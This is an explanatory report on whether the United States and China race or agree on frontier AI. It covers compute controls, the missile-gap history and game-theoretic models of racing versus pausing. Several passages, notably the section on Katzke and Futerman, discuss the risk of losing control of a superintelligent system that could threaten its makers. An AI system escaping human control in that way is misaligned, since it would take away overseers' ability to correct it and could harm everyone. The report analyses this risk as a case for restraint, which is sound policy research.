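# Racing or Agreeing: How the United States, China and Other States Approach Frontier AI

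## Who is competing to build frontier AI, and what the terms mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, while an older system might only play chess or read X-rays. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the strongest models. Both governments regard the technology as a source of economic and military power, and many researchers, including some who build it, think it could become very dangerous. Each government can try to lead on its own or try to agree with its rivals on how to develop the technology.

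The frontier is hard to define in law because it moves with every release. President Joe Biden's order of October 2023 defined it by size, requiring developers to notify the government of any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Donald Trump dropped Biden's AI policies on returning to office, and his own order of June 2026 relies on a test of ability instead. The National Security Agency is to measure new models against a secret benchmark and inform developers "as appropriate" if one counts as frontier, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Because the benchmark is secret, outsiders cannot check which models meet it, as they could at least roughly with Biden's threshold.

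### What training takes

To train a model, developers adjust billions or trillions of numerical settings, called parameters, until the model predicts text well, and then train it further on tasks. This takes electricity, data, skilled researchers and specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). In *The Closing Window*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs. A single cluster of a few GPUs can then run the finished model.

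Compute is the usual name for the processing power these chips supply. Developers keep buying more of it because more compute has reliably produced better models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute behind notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010. The compute a dollar buys took two years or more to double, so developers made up the difference by spending more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year.

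A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a standard model of the early 2020s, draws more than 25 megawatts of power, excluding cooling. The Decoder reported in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) that the world's AI chips together needed over 10 gigawatts by January 2026, roughly twice what New York City consumes. China is well placed to supply this kind of power. It generated nearly a third of the world's electricity in 2023, more than double the American output, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Its position on data is mixed, since it has 1.1 billion internet users but much of the text on the internet is in English. Barnett notes that relatively few people anywhere can do the research that advances the frontier.

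Compute is the input with the clearest gap between the United States and China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

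### Why governments reach for the chips

Compute is also the input that a government can most easily restrict. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons, all of which follow from chips being physical objects. Large clusters are hard to hide because they fill industrial buildings and draw as much power as a town. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas nobody can recall a published algorithm or dataset. Officials can count chips and measure their speed, but talent has no comparable unit. Finally, very few firms can make the chips. One Taiwanese foundry fabricates most of the chips in American AI data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and only a handful of suppliers sell the advanced lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory that chipmakers need. A state with influence over one of those suppliers can affect what a rival can build.

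Restricting compute becomes less effective over time, though. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year, according to estimates that Barnett collects. Even at the low end, a limit on training compute would need regular tightening to keep models of the same ability out of reach. Restricting chips is also much less effective once a dangerous model exists. The parameters of the top openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and no inspector could be sure of finding every copy.

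### The developers and the two governments

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are the main competitors at the frontier. Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, are behind them. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts this short list with China's industry, where dozens of companies make competitive models. The best-known are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models), Z.ai (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen) and MiniMax. ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei also have their own model families. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, and its sudden success in early 2025 wiped $1 trillion off US technology stocks. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026 trained entirely on Chinese chips.

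The gap between the two groups depends on the test and the month. On 27 October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its combined index of abilities, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 50. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model in the published highlights, scored 46. All three American companies have released newer models since. In early December MiniMax's M4 scored 47, up from 19 for its predecessor, and drew level with Kimi. Which Chinese model is best also depends on the test, since M4 did better than Kimi on one coding test and worse on another, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分* (2026).

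Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify. The leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed. The platform Hugging Face estimates that the best open models match a closed model's score two to five months later, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

Phrases like "America's lead" or "China's AI programme" obscure the fact that companies build frontier models. Companies also own most of the hardware. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Governments influence AI companies through funding, rules and purchases.

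The United States and China fund AI in different ways. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with federal AI infrastructure. His order, quoted on Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* page, describes the country as being "in a race for global technology dominance". The US government has also taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. China tends to subsidise whole sectors rather than single firms, and companies compete for much of that support at the local level. The two countries also regulate different things, with the United States limiting which chips can go to China while China regulates what AI services can do domestically.

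As a customer, a government has some influence over how companies design their products. In July 2025 Trump barred federal agencies from using models that contain "ideological biases or social agendas", in the words of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and a developer that wants federal business has to take that into account. But none of this gives a government control over a training run. If the US or Chinese government promised a rival that it would slow down, it would still have to make its companies comply.

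### Acting alone, in pairs or together

Unilateral action is what one state does by itself. In the standard example, the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China on 7 October 2022 and asked for nothing in return.

Bilateral action is what two states agree between themselves. In July 2025 the United States said it would again let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China, as part of a trade deal in which China eased its export limits on rare earths, minerals the electronics industry depends on. Emmie Hine describes the exchange in *AI's Great Power Paradox*, for the Australian Institute of International Affairs. China processes about 90% of the world's rare earths and Nvidia has 92% of the GPU market, so each side had something the other needed. The US-China talks of 2026 are also bilateral.

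Multilateral action involves many states. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration did not commit them to any specific action.

Multilateral action can fuel a race as well as restrain it, although people often equate "multilateral" with restraint and "unilateral" with racing. The H20 deal, an agreement between rivals, put more compute into Chinese hands. Allies can also race together. In July 2025, Trump signed an order to promote the export of complete packages of American AI technology to friendly countries, according to VOA's *Trump Advances US Leadership in AI*. American officials have also pressed allies to adopt their own chip controls. If allies joined these efforts, several governments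 would be acting together to stay ahead of another.

A state can also hold back alone. China has regulated algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI at home without waiting for other countries. These rules are a mild form of restraint, since they mostly govern how companies use AI and leave them free to build stronger models. Slowing frontier development itself would be riskier. Barnett warns that a state that does so unilaterally may fall behind its rivals, and concludes that lasting restraint needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others are keeping to the agreement. A policy has to specify both how many states take part and whether they aim to speed up or restrain AI development, since one does not determine the other.

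### What counts as winning

American politicians talk constantly about winning the AI race, and seldom say what the prize is. At least four meanings are in circulation.

In most news coverage, being ahead means having the best model, as measured by rankings like the one from Artificial Analysis. By that standard, American companies led throughout the autumn of 2026.

It is much less clear which country leads in the use of AI. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers reach many companies' models, Chinese models led in weekly volume for the thirtieth week running in late November 2026, with 111 of 210 trillion tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. But OpenRouter is only one platform, and its figures exclude people who use a company's own chatbot directly. Surveys of adoption give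 conflicting results, though they count different things. CSIS cites a 2024 survey in which 83% of Chinese organisations used generative AI, against 65% of American ones, and a Microsoft estimate from November 2025 that 15.4% of working-age people in China use AI, against 26.3% in the United States. Use is also a poor guide to income. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

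Others mean military superiority, where the winner is the state whose armed forces, intelligence services and hackers gain the most from AI. In his epigraph to the American AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Model rankings are weak evidence of who is winning in this sense, because much of the military value comes from fitting a model into weapons and planning. An army that does this well with last year's model may gain more than one that does it badly with the newest.

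In its most dramatic sense, winning the race means being first to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. If the first state to build it could use it to pull permanently ahead, coming second might be worth very little. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, regards this as a story told by American technology leaders and their supporters in government. He reports a Chinese academic's view that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as a person in every area, interests some people in China but does not drive Communist Party policy. One academic's account is not enough to establish what Beijing wants, but Kulacki is right that people mean different things by the race. Critics who say America is running the wrong race usually mean that the outcome will depend on how AI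 is used in factories and offices, so citing benchmark scores does not answer their objection.

The US government has since made the vocabulary more confusing. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". As the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans set. Read literally, that definition covers even a spam filter. "Super intelligence" already had a technical meaning, as Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'*, and researchers still use it in that sense. When Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, set out the administration's approach to SI at the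 UN Security Council that month, and argued against new international structures that might constrain innovation, he was talking about AI in general. Other American officials who promise leadership in super intelligence may also mean only leadership in AI.

### Timeline, October 2022 to November 2026

- 7 October 2022: The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China.
- October 2023: China announces its Global AI Governance Initiative, and Biden orders developers to report the largest training runs.
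- November 2023: The United States, China and 26 other countries sign the Bletchley Declaration, along with the European Union.
- November 2024: Biden and Xi Jinping agree that humans, and not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- January 2025: DeepSeek's success sets off a sharp fall in US technology stocks.
- July 2025: Washington publishes *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*; days later Beijing publishes a plan for global AI governance through the UN.
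- 24 November 2025: Trump launches the Genesis Mission.
- June 2026: Trump sets up a voluntary framework under which the government tests frontier models.
- 23 September 2026: Kratsios argues against new international governance structures for AI at the UN Security Council.
- 29 September 2026: Trump orders federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence".
- 23 November 2026: OpenRouter's figures put Chinese models ahead in weekly use for the thirtieth week in a row.

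## Why fear of falling behind can produce a race nobody wants

Two governments can both want AI to develop slowly and carefully and still race each other. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make a rival less safe, and the rival responds with similar steps. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, traced the problem to the lack of any world authority that could enforce promises between states. Unlike bars on a homeowner's windows, a fleet that a state builds to protect its shipping can also be used to raid its neighbours' coasts. The state's good intentions do little to reassure them, because it cannot bind its future leaders.

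Sir Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary before the First World War, told the king that a German fleet stronger than Britain's would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. Germany did build its navy against Britain, but the British overlooked that their navy already threatened German trade and colonies.

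### Two games that look alike

Jervis uses two games to describe what states in this position want. In the stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at his post, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter likes stag best, so he will stay if he trusts the others to. Other writers call the stag hunt a trust game, a trust dilemma or a coordination game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. Applied to an AI race, the two games differ only in their top two rows.

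| A state's preference | Trust game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Both hold back | Race alone |
| Second | Race alone | Both hold back |
| Third | Both race | Both race |
| Worst | Hold back alone | Hold back alone |

Reassurance can solve a trust game, because a state that is confident its rival will hold back has no reason to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state still has reason to race even when it has that confidence. Much of the argument about AI depends on which of these games the United States and China are in.

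Fear can prevent cooperation even in a trust game. A starving hunter who prefers stag and trusts his friends may still go for the rabbit, because he would not survive being wrong about them. Jervis sees the same issue in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Whether a state could survive coming second in AI is equally important, and also disputed.

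Governments also overlook options. In 1903 a British army memo assessed whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It covered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and recommended building. Jervis points out that it omitted the possibility that neither side would build. The argument that "if we don't build it, China will" omits the same possibility.

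Suspicion also reinforces itself. When the US Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that only a nation planning aggression had anything to fear from it. A government that thinks this way will treat a rival's alarm as proof that the rival plans aggression. But assuming that a rival is merely frightened can be just as dangerous. British leaders in the 1930s thought Hitler had limited grievances and tried to satisfy them. The security dilemma explains conflict between states that would both be satisfied with security, so applying it to AI requires evidence about what Beijing wants.

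### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and soon afterwards launched the first two artificial satellites. American intelligence officials concluded that the Soviet missile programme had "an extremely high priority" and might already be a crash effort. A CIA history (1975) dates the "missile gap" controversy from that estimate. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead, and their government lacked the information to settle the matter until late 1961.

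The gap became a prominent issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. Robert McNamara, who then became defence secretary, recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the Air Force and the CIA had produced different estimates of the nuclear balance. In September 1961, new information reduced the official estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers for that year from 50–100 to 10–25, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). In a memo from the same month, also in the State Department archive, the agencies' estimates range from "a few" to 125.

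The United States was expanding its own missile forces throughout these years. It is hard to say how much the false estimates contributed, since the programmes also had supporters with other motives. It is also unclear how much the Soviet Union was reacting to the United States. According to a later State Department document, the Soviet Union had 105 to 120 operational launchers by October 1963, so the force Americans had feared in 1961 did exist two years later. The Soviet build-up may have been a response to the American one, or the original Soviet plan running late, since work on every known launch complex had begun before December 1961.

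Even so, the episode shows that well-funded analysts can be badly wrong for four years about something as simple as the number of launchers. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often don't measure what they are meant to. Two rivals could each conclude that they were behind, or each conclude that they would win a confrontation.

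### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the AI race into a short mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has five quantities:

- *n*, the number of teams.
- *c*, a team's capability, which the model draws at random between 0 and µ.
- *s*, the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
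- *e*, the enmity between teams, from 0 to 1.
- µ, which sets how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so at full enmity (*e* = 1) it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

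Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and that all of them have chosen the same *s*. One team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs ε/*n*. Safety settles where the gain and the cost are equal:

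*s* = µ/(*en*), or 1 if that comes to more than 1.

At this level, no team can do better by changing only its own choice, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Teams are less safe when there are more of them or more enmity between them, and safer when skill matters more than risk-taking.

A team's choice of safety level depends on what it knows about its rivals' capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). If everyone's capability is public, the leading team chooses Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. A team with a small lead must forgo almost all precautions, because otherwise the runner-up could overtake it by taking slightly fewer.

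With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster when teams know nobody's strength, 33% when they know only their own, and 42% when they know everyone's. Halving the enmity reduces the last two figures to 19% and 23%. With five teams at full enmity, the risk is 60% even when teams know nobody's strength, and about 67% in the other two cases. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that Stafford and colleagues found closely matched rivals particularly dangerous, and that safety spending can even raise the risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

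Ignorance made things worse in the missile gap, but the model differs from that case in two ways. First, its ignorant teams know the range of capabilities that rivals might have and the odds of each, so they do not imagine the worst. American officials in 1957 had no such knowledge. Second, the model has no agreements, so nobody needs to find out whether a rival is keeping one. Jervis argues that inspection helps when each side is willing to hold back if the other does. An inspector could confirm that a rival was holding back without revealing how close it was to a breakthrough, which would keep most of the information that could make the race more dangerous private.

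### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Armstrong and colleagues' model assumes that a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's total victory. This makes risk-taking look more sensible than it would to a government that fears extinction more than defeat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and their best choice depends on four variables.

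The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead in computing power, research and wealth. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the winner takes everything. *C* is the harm an uncontrolled superintelligence would do to both states, measured against a safe win worth 1, and it has no upper limit. Technological uncertainty, σ, is doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence. In the formulas, a larger σ reduces the effect of both a lead and a sprint.

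In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses and still wins faces no risk of catastrophe, while a state that races and wins faces a 15% chance. They chose that figure after looking at surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% thought there was at least a one-in-ten chance of outcomes that bad. An older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. 15% is a reasonable compromise, but the surveys covered the risk from advanced AI in general, while the model's figure should include only the risk that racing adds. The two differ because few people would expect even a careful project to be entirely safe.

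Different values of the variables produce four "worlds":

- In Preemption, both states race, because each fears the other's victory more than it fears catastrophe.
- In Trust, both would rather pause together than race together, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake a responsible rival.
- In Safe Harmony, catastrophe looks so costly that both states pause.

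With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas put two equal rivals in Preemption when *C* is below about 1.6, in Trust when it is between about 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony above that. Doubling the uncertainty to σ = 0.2 lowers the two boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2. If σ stays at 0.1 but one state has a lead of 0.2, that state wins 88% of the time when both make the same choice, and the Trust world disappears. Both states then race when *C* is below about 1.4, only the laggard races when it is between about 1.4 and 3.6, and both pause above that. When one country is clearly ahead, reassuring it does little good, and the hard part is giving the laggard a reason to stop.

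Roussel and colleagues present σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, yet in their equations one of the states always builds it. One state also wins even when both pause, so what they call a moratorium is closer to a slow, careful contest than to a halt.

### A worked example

A simpler model than the one Roussel and colleagues use, with round numbers for illustration, makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Two equal states each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that does harm *C* to each state. A pausing state's win is always safe. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, and a state that races alone wins 90% of the time.

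Start with *W* = 1, so that a safe loss is worth nothing. A state's expected results are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.15*C* = 0.1 − 0.135*C* |
| **Race** | 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) = 0.765 − 0.135*C* | 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15*C* = 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

If the rival pauses, racing is better when 0.765 − 0.135*C* is more than 0.5, which is true when *C* is below 0.265/0.135, or about 2. If the rival races, racing is better when 0.425 − 0.15*C* is more than 0.1 − 0.135*C*, which is true when *C* is below 0.325/0.015, or about 22.

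Below 2, a state's best choice is to race no matter what its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state would get 0.5 if both paused but at most 0.425 if both raced. Between 2 and 22, a state's best choice is to match its rival, so the game becomes a trust game. Above 22, pausing is best whatever the rival does.

The upper threshold is so high because pausing while a rival races reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 13.5%, but cuts the state's own chance of winning from 50% to 10%. A government that believes the race is reckless, and that catastrophe would be ten times as bad as victory would be good, can still be right to join once the other side has started.

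If the winner's advantage is only half as large (*W* = 0.5), a safe loss is worth 0.5. Pausing together gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Racing alone gives 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.815 − 0.135*C*, which is better than pausing together only when *C* is below 0.065/0.135, or about 0.5. Against a racing rival, pausing gives 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.85 × 0.5 − 0.15*C*) = 0.4825 − 0.135*C*, and racing gives 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.5 − 0.15*C* = 0.6375 − 0.15*C*. Racing is better when *C* is below 0.155/0.015, or about 10. A government that expects to live tolerably well after losing needs to fear catastrophe much less before it prefers a pause.

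The example also shows how much trust a state needs before it pauses in a trust game. Let *W* = 1 and *C* = 5. If the rival pauses, a state gains 0.41 by pausing too (0.5 against 0.09). If the rival races, it loses 0.25 by pausing (−0.575 against −0.325). It should therefore pause if it thinks the rival's chance of pausing is above 0.25/(0.25 + 0.41), or 38%. At *C* = 2.5 it would need to be 80% sure, and at *C* = 10 only 14%. A government that fears catastrophe more should therefore need less inspection before it agrees to pause.

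All of this depends heavily on the assumed numbers:

| Winner's advantage | Catastrophe risk from racing | Lone racer wins | Racing dominates below | Pausing dominates above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 90% | 2.0 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 90% | 0.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 5% | 90% | 7.9 | 75 |
| 1 | 15% | 70% | 0.9 | 2.8 |

The table shows the direction in which each assumption changes the outcome, but readers can't use it to determine where the United States and China stand, because nobody has measured any of these quantities.

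### Why it may be a game of trust

Supporters of racing usually assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and aware of this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both but argue that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

One danger of a race is war. If China knows that an American superintelligence could neutralise its nuclear deterrent, it has good reason to attack American data centres or chip plants before the project is finished. It could also try to steal the work. If the theft succeeds, the United States loses its lead, but if security is too good for theft, an attack becomes more tempting.

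The race also makes people more likely to lose control of the system. A gradual improvement would give rivals time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in ability. Such a leap leaves little time to work out how to control the system, and a system that could defeat every army in the world would threaten its makers as much as anyone.

A country that enters the race to defend democracy could also lose its own democracy, because the few people in charge of such a system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that the country had over everyone else.

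Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that both governments would prefer joint restraint to winning, which makes this a trust game. They illustrate it with 10 points each for mutual restraint, 1 each for mutual racing, 2 for a state that races alone and 0 for the state it leaves behind. They also explain why a government might still race. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they do not. If they regard Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, they will build it. They would stop if their estimate of the Chinese risk fell below 10%, and verification could lower it that far without changing anybody's values.

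The argument is persuasive about war and loss of control, but less so about power at home. A coup would be a disaster for the public, but the people who decide whether to race might end up in charge. The argument also depends heavily on the size of the risk of losing control, on which Katzke and Futerman deliberately take no position. In the worked example, a government that put the risk at 1% would face a trust game only if *C* were above about 43.

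*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American think tank RAND, reduces the same question to one inequality. Coming first is worth *A* and coming second *B*. If either country speeds up at the expense of safety, both lose *c*. A careful country has a chance *x*, below one half, of beating a hasty one. Speeding up alone therefore adds 0.5 − *x* to a country's chance of coming first, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). Despite the report's title, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma only if this gain is more than *c*. If it is less, they are in a coordination game.

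They also consider a version in which the countries choose again each round until one succeeds. Cooperation can then last, even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, if steady development brings large benefits along the way and success seems far off. As success seems nearer, the final prize outweighs those benefits, so two governments in that position would find it easier to agree early than late. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation too.

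The strongest disagreement is over how likely doom must be before restraint makes sense. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who thinks deterrence cannot work unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. In reply, the post presents a model in which a pause means that nobody builds anything. A side that builds alone then gives up the status quo for a gamble between victory and doom. At a 15% chance of doom, the gamble is not worth taking if doom is more than about 5.7 times as bad as victory is good (0.85/0.15). The harm of losing to the rival does not affect this threshold, because a rival that has stopped cannot win.

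In the model of Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, the winner's advantage matters even when both sides pause, because someone still wins eventually. An agreement that only made the race more careful would leave each government worrying about who would come first. A complete halt would remove that worry while both sides kept to it, but would also delay any benefits they hoped to gain.

### Where the models fit badly

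The players in these games are countries, which do not make decisions as one person does. The Air Force and the CIA disagreed about how many missiles the Soviet Union had. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president also competes in elections every four years, and may favour short-term gains that a patient state would refuse. The officials who would lose budgets or influence in a pause are often the ones who advise on whether the rival can be trusted.

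Companies also race, for their own reasons. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments decide how fast their companies go, yet they also describe overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, and mention that Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks. American companies would compete with one another for customers even if China had no AI industry. Armstrong and colleagues' result about extra teams is a warning here, because a race that looks from Washington as if it has two players may have five or ten.

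Governments may also disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be. In the worked example with *W* = 1, if one government puts *C* at 1 and the other at 10, the first races whatever the other does. The second would have paused with a rival that shared its estimate, but its best choice against a racer is to race too. One government that underestimates the danger is therefore enough to start a race, even if the other judges the danger correctly.

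Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered over 30,000 signatures; a poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction; and new government institutes for AI safety. This is good evidence of what researchers and the Western public think, but weaker evidence of what decision-makers think. Nearly all of it comes from outside China, and Trump has since abandoned one of their main examples of political action, Biden's October 2023 order.

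Leaders' beliefs about the winner's advantage matter just as much. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which, taken literally, sets *W* at 1. A government that believes this will act on it, whether or not the real advantage would be that large.

The models also describe a much narrower competition than the one in the news. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology, found that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI is useful throughout the economy rather than being a particular weapon. A country could keep competing in chips, factory robots and office software while holding back from superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from this civilian work. That is optimistic, because the same chips and data centres can serve both. A rival that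 cannot tell the difference may respond to a civilian build-up as if it were a race to superintelligence.

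## The case for American dominance

Many American politicians and writers think the United States should try to win the AI race, and that trying to end it would be a mistake. They argue that the first country to build a decisive capability will set the rules for everyone else, and that China will keep building whatever Washington does. If so, an American slowdown would give China the lead. A government that believed this would put the winner's advantage near its maximum and the rival's chance of pausing near zero. In the worked example above, such a government should race unless it thinks a catastrophe would be more than about 22 times as bad as victory would be good.

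### From an essay to official policy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the case at length in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. According to a reader's *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expects AI that matches human experts to speed up AI research, leading to superintelligence about a year later. Superintelligence would accelerate every field of science and technology, giving its owner a decisive military advantage. If China got there first, the Communist Party might be able to establish a totalitarian world order that nobody could overturn. In an interview quoted in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), Aschenbrenner said the contest would decide "whether liberal democracy survives, whether the CCP survives".

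Aschenbrenner also sees danger in AI itself. He calls controlling systems much smarter than people an unsolved but solvable problem, and warns that a rapid jump in ability could end in catastrophe. He wants the United States to have a healthy lead partly so that it has time to deal with this. A lead is worth little if a rival can steal the research behind it, and he accuses the American labs of handing China the key secrets "on a silver platter". He expects the government to recognize these risks around 2027 and take charge of a national project, backed by a coalition of democracies.

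On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, a reference to the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. It was the first of the Commission's 32 recommendations, MeriTalk reported. The Commission also judged the two countries "neck and neck", according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. But that judgement covered a range of important technologies, with the leader varying from one to another, so it is weak evidence that China was close to AGI or even trying to build it.

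In the White House's *Winning the Race* (2025), usually called the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration adopted the goal of winning but described a different prize. According to a passage quoted in Asia Times, whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economically and militarily. By this measure, a country could win with models that were good but not the best, if most of the world built on them. Although the plan is premised on a race, Emmie Hine, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, counted only three substantive references to China in it.

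In testimony to a House committee a month earlier, Beall (2025) distinguished two races. The first was between the United States and China for commercial dominance, which he called a familiar kind of great-power competition. The second was a race towards superintelligence, which he described as humanity against time and its own creation. Many arguments for dominance conflate the two, although the races call for different policies.

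### Trump on winning

Trump has seldom explained what winning would mean. In July 2026 he told CNBC that the country in first place would "really win the race", and that America was "substantially number one", according to IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). On 13 September, a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins". He accepted the need for some regulation, without giving details, and suggested that winning would help with the risks, according to *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026).

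The next day Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and claimed that only China was happy about it, as reported in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Calling the danger a hoax is a different argument from saying that America must beat China, because a hoax would be no reason to slow down even if China had no AI industry. If the danger is real, Trump has not explained why winning would reduce it.

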